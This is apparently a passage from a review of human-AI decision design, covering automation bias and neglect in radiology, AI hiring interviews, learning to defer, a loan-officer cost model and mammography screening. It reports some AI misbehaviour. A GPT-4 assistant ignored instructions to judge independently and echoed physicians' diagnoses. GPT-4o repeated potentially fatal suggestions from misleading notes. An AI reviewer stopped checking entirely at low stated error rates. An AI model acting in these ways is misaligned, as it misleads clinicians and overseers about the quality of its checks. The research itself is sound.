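A language model can write a list of options as well as filter one. When it writes the list, a person has no rejected options to check. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that the model's vendor partly determines what the list can contain. Vendors fine-tune their models towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm, a process called alignment. Their customers can change the instructions but not that training.

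Park gave models 20 business scenarios, each with two defensible options, and then added reasons to change the recommendation, such as a crisis or pressure from competitors. The open-weight model Llama changed its recommendation much less readily after alignment training than before it. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid, but Park could not compare them with their untrained versions, so the cause of their rigidity is less certain. Some of this rigidity is intentional, and few firms would want a model that recommends hiding a safety fault whenever sales are poor. But rigidity may also keep a legitimate option out of the recommendations a manager sees, and rewording the request may not produce it.

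### Trusting a recommendation too much or too little

When AI recommends a verdict and the person can still see the case, they can in principle correct any mistake, but whether they do depends on how they weigh the advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly, with little difference between novices and experts. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%, so experience gave only some protection against automation bias.

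People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they were overruling. If staff often overrule the AI, their organisation can't tell from the frequency alone whether they are correcting its mistakes or ignoring good advice.

How often people override an AI can also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned which findings to trust, or they may have started checking less carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring,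 but missed or mistaken diagnoses could have increased without measurably changing it.

### Why better advice did not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight experts give to AI advice and whether it improves their decisions. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned only from X-rays, so only the radiologists could use the clinical history.

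The researchers used three designs because each had a weakness. Most radiologists read different patients in each condition, so nobody could remember an earlier answer. A second group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings. A third group read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it. The researchers compared every answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

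The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

The average concealed two opposite effects. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence:

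log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (weight of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds before seeing it).

The weight of the evidence is the logarithm of the probability of the AI's prediction if the disease is present divided by its probability if the disease is absent. For someone who uses independent evidence correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1. Automation bias means that *b* is greater than *d*, and automation neglect means that *b* is less than *d*. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, which is strong neglect. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease has a 20% probability, and independent evidence from the AI should multiply the odds by 16. The correct probability is then 80%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would arrive at 38%.

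Neglect alone can't explain the harm, because someone who adjusts their estimate too little in the right direction still benefits. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, a prediction based on the same shadow adds little, but the radiologist counts the shadow twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although using the evidence correctly would have lowered them. The loan officer faces the same risk if the officer and the AI are both reacting to the same missed payment.

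Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to an unassisted radiologist, which supports dividing the work by case. Their AI dates from 2019, and a newer one would be more accurate, but that wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since giving too little weight to advice does more harm as the advice gets better. Practice might help more. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, but many of them might have learned to use it better over months of work. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect, so the pattern isn't limited to radiologists.

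These results seem to contradict the mammography experiment, in which radiologists followed bad advice too readily. One possible reason is that the mammography suggestions were single grades, which radiologists could simply adopt, whereas the chest X-ray predictions were probabilities that they had to combine with their own estimates. Loan officers won't necessarily have either problem just because radiologists did.

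Some people benefit more from AI help than others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the chest X-ray data using all 15 diagnostic questions on which the AI gave predictions. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI tended to gain more, as did those whose confidence matched their accuracy. For example, of two radiologists who are right 90% of the time, the one who is 91% confident on average would be expected to gain more than the one who is 99% confident. These are associations, and they were weaker in some parts of the data, but they suggest choosing reviewers partly by how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. A lender could measure this by asking officers how sure they are of each decision.

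### Whether explanations help

Having the AI explain its recommendations may not help people accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from an AI about as accurate as the participants, on tasks that included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The AI's recommendations improved people's performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

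Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, where people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. People had less to gain from using an explanation when the maze was simple or the explanation was hard to follow.

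Together these experiments suggest that an explanation helps if it lets the person verify the answer easily, and otherwise may only make the answer more persuasive. A loan officer can check in a minute whether "the monthly repayment would exceed the applicant's income after rent", but can't easily check that "the spending pattern resembles that of past defaulters", even if that accurately describes the model's calculation. The lender should therefore ask the AI for figures and where in the file they come from.

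### AI interviews and human hiring decisions

AI can also collect the information a person then uses to decide, without shortlisting or recommending anybody. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI covered the same topics as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whether to make an offer.

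| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Share that led to a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Median time from interview to offer, among successful remote hires | 2.6 days | 6.7 days |

Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to still be in the job after a month, which suggests that the recruiters hadn't made more offers simply by becoming more lenient. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. They attribute the gains partly to the AI's interviews varying less in quality than those of many different recruiters.

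The recruiters gave interview scores less weight after AI interviews than after human ones, and relied more on the language test. An interview score one standard deviation higher went with a rise in the chance of an offer of 9 percentage points after a human interview and 4 after an AI interview. After adjusting for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs, the figures were 10 and 7. This resembles automation neglect, but it may be reasonable, because recruiters who conduct an interview also remember things that a three-point score leaves out.

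The experiment also shows that an AI-first sequence can slow hiring. The AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted, and the median time from application to first day at work rose from 19 to 22 days. During the interviews, about 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected another 7%.

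Entry-level call-centre work has high turnover and a standard interview, which makes it a favourable setting for AI interviews. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. He became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study ended.

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI interviews help recruiters build better shortlists for technical jobs. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only each applicant's CV and an automatic score for how well it matched the job, while others also saw a report on the interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed the finalists. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with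 29% of the others. The AI interviews seem to have helped partly by testing what applicants claimed. In a second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency.

The second experiment, with 34,493 applications for one junior job, found a 20-point advantage, but the plausible range includes zero. The first result is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1 to 34 points. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the interviews, and passing the final interview isn't the same as doing the job well.

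Both experiments also had a less visible drawback. About three quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes, never completed it, so the requirement shortened the list before the AI or the recruiter had judged anyone. Aka and colleagues found that those who dropped out were less likely to report a new job five months later, even compared with those who failed the interview, which suggests that many weren't looking very hard. But Aka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues in which a similar requirement deterred the most qualified applicants, and women in particular. An employer that measures only the quality of its finalists would not notice that it had lost such applicants.

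### When the loan officer's review pays

In the AI-first version of the loan example, the officer reads the 760 applications that the AI approves, and refuses 108 sound ones and 30 of the 40 unsound ones. The AI has already refused 80 sound applications, so the total is 188 false refusals and 10 false approvals, at a cost of 238 units. The AI alone costs 280 units, so the officer's review saves 42.

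That saving depends on the officer judging the files as well as if the AI had never seen them. Only 1 in 19 files is unsound, and each arrives with the AI's approval, so an officer could easily become less suspicious. The table shows what happens if the officer lets through more of the AI's 40 false approvals but still refuses 15% of the sound applications.

| Share of the AI's false approvals that the officer passes | False approvals | Cost |
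|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 238 |
| 46% | 18.4 | 280 |
| 60% | 24 | 308 |
| 100% | 40 | 388 |

Above 46%, the lender would be better off without the review. At 60%, the officer still saves 80 units by catching 16 bad loans, but loses 108 by turning away sound borrowers.

An officer who approved everything the AI approved would cost the lender only 280 units, plus a salary. Blind acceptance is wasteful but less harmful than accepting the AI's mistakes while overruling its correct decisions, which can happen if the officer objects to things that have little to do with repayment, such as an unusual job title. A bad loan costs five times as much as a lost customer, so the review pays only if the officer refuses fewer than five sound applications for every unsound one. That ratio starts at 3.6 and rises to 6.75 when the officer lets through 60% of the AI's false approvals.

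Having the officer also reconsider everyone the AI refused would add 132 units to the cost, the same as if all of them appealed. The main weakness of a shortlist is that nobody sees what the AI removed. For this lender, that saves money, but 68 sound applicants whom the officer would have approved are refused.

Even a careful review has to be cheap to be worthwhile. The saving of 42 units, spread over 760 files, is about 0.055 units per file. If losing a sound borrower costs the lender $500, the officer's review of each file must cost less than about $28.

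## Letting AI decide some cases and pass on the rest

In the AI-first version of the loan example, the officer reads 760 files, most of which the AI has already judged correctly. The lender could instead let the AI decide the applications it is confident about and pass only the doubtful ones to the officer, much as Agarwal and colleagues recommend for chest X-rays.

In a split by case, either the AI or the officer decides each application alone. No second judgment can correct a mistake, as it could in a sequence, where both can work on the same application and whoever comes second can change the result. The lender's main design problem is choosing the rule that assigns each application to the AI or the officer.

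### When the AI should pass a case on

The AI should pass a case on if

AI's expected error cost > person's expected error cost + cost of the person's time.

An expected error cost is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the cost of that mistake. Suppose the AI accurately estimates the probability *p* that an applicant is unsound, so that about 10% of the applicants it rates at 10% are unsound. Approving an applicant then has an expected cost of 5*p* units, and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The AI chooses the option with the lower expected cost, and that is its expected error cost for the applicant.

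The officer wrongly refuses 15% of sound applicants and wrongly approves 25% of unsound ones. That gives an expected cost of 0.15(1 − *p*) + 0.25 × 5*p*, or 0.15 + 1.1*p*. If reading a file costs another 0.05 units, the AI should pass it on when

the smaller of 5*p* and 1 − *p* > 0.2 + 1.1*p*.

This is true when *p* is between about 5% and 38%. The AI should approve applicants below that range, refuse those above it and pass the rest to the officer. An applicant with a 50% chance of being unsound is a clear refusal, because refusing costs 0.5 units on average and approving costs 2.5. A rule that passed on the cases the AI was least certain about would therefore send the officer some applicants the AI should refuse.

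The cost of the officer's time also varies. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people checking AI drafts, notes that every minute spent on one draft delays all the others in the queue. The risk at which a check becomes worthwhile therefore rises when reviewers are busy, and falls when a missed error would be expensive. If a backlog raised the cost of the officer's time from 0.05 to 0.2 units per file, the lender should narrow the range to between 9% and 31%. Above 0.5 units, the lender shouldn't send the officer any applications.

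### What the split saves the lender

Suppose the AI finds 700 applications clear, of which 600 are sound. It makes 20 false refusals and 8 false approvals among them. Of the other 300 applications, 200 are sound, and the AI would make 60 false refusals and 32 false approvals if it decided them. The officer decides these 300 instead.

| | AI decides all 1,000 | Split, officer has the usual error rates | Split, officer does worse on doubtful files |
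|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| False approvals | 40 | 33 | 48 |
| Share of decisions right | 88% | 91.7% | 88.2% |
| Cost | 280 | 215 | 310 |

With the usual error rates, the split costs 65 units less than full delegation, or about 0.22 units less for each of the 300 files the officer reads. If a unit is worth $500, the split saves the lender money over full delegation as long as the officer's work costs less than about $108 per file. The AI-first sequence costs 23 units more than the split and has the officer read 760 files, so its limit is about $28 per file.

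But the officer, like the AI, may find the doubtful files harder. The last column assumes that, among these files, the officer misjudges 25% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. The split then costs 30 units more than using the AI alone. The split still gets slightly more decisions right, so a lender that measured only accuracy would keep it.

The officer's overall record could be the same in both versions. An officer who wrongly refuses 25% of the 200 doubtful sound applicants and just under 12% of the 600 clear ones wrongly refuses 15% overall. The lender therefore has to test the officer on the kind of file the AI would pass on. If the officer does badly on those files, the lender could also pass fewer of them to the officer. Under the rule above, with those higher error rates and a reading cost of 0.05 units, the officer should see only applicants whose probability of being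 unsound is between about 9% and 25%.

### Learning to defer

Early computer science research on classifiers that can decline to answer did not consider who would answer instead. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, trace this approach, called learning to reject, to work by Chow. It usually assigns the same fixed penalty to every declined case, so the classifier declines whenever its expected penalty for error is higher. Punzi and colleagues note that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much this helps in practice, given that the cases that are hard for the classifier may be just as hard for the person.

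In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed also training the rule on the person's strengths and weaknesses, which they called learning to defer. They gave the example of an AI that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A classifier that uses only its own uncertainty would pass such cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the AI should decide despite its uncertainty. And if the doctor knows some other illness especially well, the AI should pass those cases to the doctor even when it is fairly confident. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to reject is the special case in which the person is equally good at every kind of case.

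The same reasoning applies to bias. If a loan officer is more biased than the AI against applicants from one neighbourhood, the AI should pass on fewer of those applicants' files. Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, and found it could make the whole system more accurate and fairer. A lender would need records of its officers' decisions to know which of these descriptions fits them.

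Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train such a rule. For every past case, they need the correct answer and the person's answer. They treat "pass it on" as an extra answer alongside the usual ones, and the model assigns each answer a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In the version that counts all mistakes equally, training minimises

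−log(probability of the correct answer) − *m* × log(probability of "pass it on"),

where *m* is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The model thus learns to favour passing on the kinds of case that the person has usually judged correctly.

Suppose 70% of applications of a certain type are sound, and the officer judges applications of that type correctly 80% of the time. With enough data and a flexible model, training gives "approve", "refuse" and "pass it on" probabilities in the ratio 70 : 30 : 80, or 39%, 17% and 44%. The model therefore passes the application on, which is correct because the officer is right 80% of the time and always approving would be right only 70% of the time. If the officer were right only 60% of the time, "approve" would have the highest probability. A lender would use the more general version, which allows different mistakes to have different costs.

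A simpler method is to train the AI as usual, estimate separately how often the person is right, and give each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the AI is a simple model. In their example, the expert judges the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple model trained on everybody does badly on both groups, but one trained together with the rule for passing on cases can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

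More capable models weaken this argument because they have less need to specialise. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) raises the question of how anyone could outperform an AI that makes the best possible use of its data. One way is to have information that the AI lacks, which Mozannar and Sontag's setup allows for. A lender with a very good AI should therefore send the officer the files where more can be found out, for example by phoning an employer.

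Training the two together doesn't guarantee a good split, either. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) shows that earlier methods can fail to find a good division of the cases even when a perfect one exists. It also proves that finding a good division is NP-hard even for simple linear models, so no known method is both fast and always successful. The paper's own exact method works only for problems of moderate size.

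The need for data is probably a bigger obstacle for most organisations. Ideally, the person who receives the deferred cases would also have judged every case in the training data, which Punzi and colleagues consider impractical in most real settings. They report that training the AI first and the rule afterwards works better when people have judged only a small part of the data, since the AI can still learn from all of it. People also change, so a rule trained on last year's officers could send files to someone who has since left or become careless. The analysis in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, doesn't cover experts who change their behaviour or aren't always available.

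The lender can keep checking the rule by sending the officer a few clear files at random. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind researchers recommend a similar practice to keep people's skills from fading. The random files would also show whether the officer judges any clear applications better than the AI.

### How well the rules find the right cases

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compared a learned rule with a simple confidence threshold on images that people had labelled. The simple rule used the classifier when its confidence was at least 50%, and otherwise picked one of three experts at random. The learned rule was more accurate and had a lower overall cost, partly because it chose better experts for each image. However, each "expert" combined many people's labels, with extra errors added, and picking experts at random is easy to beat.

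An organisation can also find doubtful cases without any record of human decisions. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system in which two AI agents extract data from clinical trials and a reviewer checks the entries on which they disagree. These made up 15.6% of the entries but contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%. Reviewing the same number of entries at random would have raised it only to 93%, even if the reviewer corrected every error, which real reviewers won't do. The other 60% of the errors were never reviewed, in many cases presumably because both agents had made the same mistake.

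### Designing an AI for the cases it will get

The person can also choose which cases the AI decides. Someone who uses a shopping agent, for example, decides which purchases to hand over, and the agent then buys without asking again. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to build an AI for this arrangement when neither party can see the whole situation. The user knows what kind of purchase it is but not the state of the market, while the agent knows the market but not the user's needs. The user therefore has to hand over either all or none of the purchases that look alike to them.

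The table uses the numbers from their worked example, applied to shopping. Each number in the first four rows is the highest price worth paying, and all 16 situations are equally likely. The last two rows show the prices two agents would pay.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
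| Purchase D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Agent built for all purchases | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| Agent built for A, B and D | 5.3 | 2.7 | 40 | 0 |

The user can handle purchase C perfectly, since the right price is always 40, and should hand over the others. A general agent, built for all purchases, averages each column, so purchase C raises the prices it pays for everything else. A specialised agent, built only for A, B and D, leaves C out of the average. Greenwood and colleagues measure performance by the average squared error, which is 204 for the user alone, 202 for the general agent alone and 54.5 when the two share the purchases. It falls to 5.3 when the user shares them with the specialised agent instead.

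The specialised agent would be the worse choice to work alone, with an error of 268. A firm that chose its AI by comparing how well systems work alone would therefore reject the one that works best with its staff. But if the user hands over purchase C by mistake, the specialised agent's error is 1,049, compared with 590 for the general agent. Greenwood and colleagues assume that users know, for example from experience, which purchases the agent handles better than they do. A firm whose staff are new to the system may be better off with the general agent at first.

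Finding the best set of cases to design for is also NP-hard in general, although there are fast methods for some types of problem. A designer could build an agent, see which cases people use it for, retrain it on those cases and repeat. This doesn't always produce the best agent, but in simulations it often did quite well. For instance, if the lender's officers already handle all self-employed applicants themselves, the lender could try retraining its AI without those files.

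A separate system can decide whether the person or the AI acts. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, simulated a car shared by a human driver and an automated one. An AI manager chose who drove, stepping in only when the car broke a limit, such as getting too close to another vehicle. In some cases the team scored up to 187% of what the better driver achieved alone. Driving requires continuing control, unlike reviewing loan applications, which an officer can finish one at a time.

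### When better AI makes people check less

Some organisations add a middle option, in which the AI drafts a decision and a person reviews it. *Who Should Do What?* (2025) models a coordinator who assigns each task to the AI, to a person, or to the AI with human review. In the model, the reviewer's effort can change with the AI's accuracy, so a rule for assigning tasks that works with today's AI may not work with a more accurate one.

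*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) explains why reviewers' effort could fall as AI improves. Careful checking changes the final result only when the AI has made an error. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $25 to justify the effort. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $250. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the required bonus grows without limit.

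Related models suggest that people may not notice when their checking has stopped being useful. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. These mathematical models of reviewers leave out professional pride and the fear of being blamed for a disaster.

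*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how an AI reviewer's effort changes with the error rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and could look up as many as nine lines in each. Looking up one line caught 32% of the faulty drafts, three lines caught 48%, and nine caught them all. The reviewer checked more when it was told that errors were more common, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either no lines or all nine. It switched from none to all nine at a stated error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. If other reviewers behave the same way, a small improvement in the AI's accuracy could end the checking. But the test covered only one model on one task, and people may reduce their effort more gradually.

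Splitting by case should reduce this problem. In the split, 1 in 3 files the officer reviews is unsound, compared with 1 in 19 in the AI-first sequence, and the officer has no AI verdict to accept. But no one checks the AI's decisions on the other 700 files.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The main trial evidence for assigning cases by AI comes from breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each examination in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

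Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the detection and workload results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
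|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm.

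The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last round. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the standard the researchers set in advance, that AI support should not raise the rate by 20% or more, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

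In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, so the cases were not fully divided between AI and people. The AI decided how much human attention each mammogram received. It also showed the radiologists its risk scores and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas, which they were meant to turn on only after reading the images themselves. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms over low-risk ones. The radiologists still used their own judgment. They were told to recall every woman in roughly the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them.

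The trial cannot separate the effects of the assignment rule and this help. Taking the second reader away from more than 90% of the images would by itself hardly increase the number of cancers found, so the scores and marks probably explain most of the rise in detection. The assignment rule explains the fall in workload. A hospital that copied the rule but hid the AI's output from its radiologists probably wouldn't get the same results.

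Sixteen radiologists took part, nearly all with more than five years' screening experience, and the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Non-randomised studies elsewhere found changes in the same direction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, cites one in which detection rose by 17% while reading fell by 34%, and another in which detection rose by 18%.

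A Norwegian study suggests that going further and letting the AI clear the lower-scoring images alone would be risky. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) applied two versions of an AI model to past mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. Even with the newer version, about 1 in 15 of these cancers would have gone unread if radiologists had looked only at images with the top score. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the interval cancers, so more than half of those would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule. Because the two versions score differently, a software update can also change which women get a second reader, even if the hospital keeps the same rule.

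## Letting a person go first and AI second

In a human-first sequence, a person works on a case before the AI does. The person may select a few options for the AI to evaluate, as when a couple picks eight flats and a program compares the commutes. Or the person may make a judgment for the AI to check, as when a doctor writes a prescription and software compares it with the patient's other medicines.

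### Selecting options and checking answers

The first form suits decisions with few serious candidates and a lot of data on each, such as a manufacturer's choice of which company to buy. Carpanese adds that the managers need to be confident in their candidates, because the AI will not consider any others.

It also helps if the AI is better than the person at telling the finalists apart, but even then the gain can be small. In the earlier example of three suppliers, the more accurate AI does barely better choosing from the buyer's shortlist of two than choosing from all three. The shortlist is therefore useful mainly when the AI can't search the whole market or the buyer has information the AI lacks.

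The second form suits work in which mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid. For example, a doctor might overlook one of a patient's 12 medicines. This form is slower because the person and the AI both do the same task, and it saves the person no work.

### How a person's errors reach the AI

If the managers consider only companies run by people they know, the AI will rank only those companies, and the best target may not be among them. Carpanese warns that an AI relying on people's earlier work can amplify discrimination, favouritism and systematic errors. The ranking may also look more objective than the list it is based on. The managers could test their list by adding a few companies they left out and seeing whether the AI ranks any of them above their original choices.

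When a person's judgment is part of the input, a language model may repeat it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and an assistant built on GPT-4. One group could use the assistant from the start. The other group wrote down their own diagnoses first and then pasted them into the assistant along with the case. The assistant had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't, so a physician could easily mistake its agreement for a second opinion.

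Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's notes affect the accuracy of AI diagnoses. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight language models in 21 configurations, with and without the notes. Notes that included the correct diagnosis among several others made the models 20 percentage points more likely to list it, though part of that gain must be copying. Notes that left it out made the models 5 points less likely to list it on average, but the drop was 30 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

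A model that resists bad arguments may resist good ones too. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 86% of correct arguments when its own diagnosis was wrong, and rejected 54% of misleading arguments when its diagnosis was right. With more reasoning, it rejected 94% of the misleading arguments but accepted only 26% of the correct ones. An organisation therefore can't assume that a model that changes its answer less often is a better checker.

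The simplest remedy is to get the AI's answer before showing it the person's. If the AI needs the person's notes, the person can begin them with a statement of doubt. In three models that Lopez and colleagues tested, a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered the diagnoses lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good notes. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions repeated by the models from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful ones. Newer models may be less suggestible, but asking for the AI's answer first takes little effort with any model.

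### Machine review in baseball and tennis

People may also judge differently when they know a machine can overrule them. Professional sport offers unusually good evidence because cameras record the right answer. In the 2026 baseball season, players could challenge an umpire's call on a pitch and have an automated system review it. Blum (2026) reported in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* that the system overturned 54% of the challenged calls. Players challenge calls they believe are wrong, so this figure isn't the umpires' overall error rate. Catchers' challenges succeeded far more often than batters', so a review that happens only on request is most useful to people who are good at spotting mistakes.

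In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied tennis officials before and after 2006, when players gained the right to challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, decided each challenge, and a screen showed the crowd the result. The system had also recorded where balls landed at some earlier tournaments, so the researchers could measure the officials' accuracy in both periods.

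When Hawk-Eye could review their calls, officials called more close balls "in". For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls landing up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. A likely reason is that the two mistakes have different consequences. If Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call, the challenger usually wins the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

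The possibility of being corrected by a machine didn't seem to make officials less careful. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, but this difference could be due to chance. The evidence for the shift towards calling balls "in" is stronger but not conclusive, since tournaments did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically clear.

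A similar shift could help or hurt the lender. Suppose the AI checks only the loan officer's approvals, and the officer becomes more lenient, refusing 10% of sound applications instead of 15% and approving 35% of unsound ones instead of 25%. The officer's decisions alone would now cost the lender 430 units instead of 370. With the AI's check, however, the cost falls from 238 to 222, because the AI catches most of the extra bad loans. A lender that evaluated the officer separately would try to reverse the change, even though it saves money.

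### Committing before seeing the AI's answer

A person can go first and still make the final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual experimental procedure, in which participants make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Comparing the first and final answers shows how much people rely on the AI. Committing to an answer first might also reduce automation bias, since people have to form their own view before they can adopt the AI's.

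Making a judgment before seeing the AI's makes people more independent, but not more selective about when to agree with it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two groups of veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the findings. The second group agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

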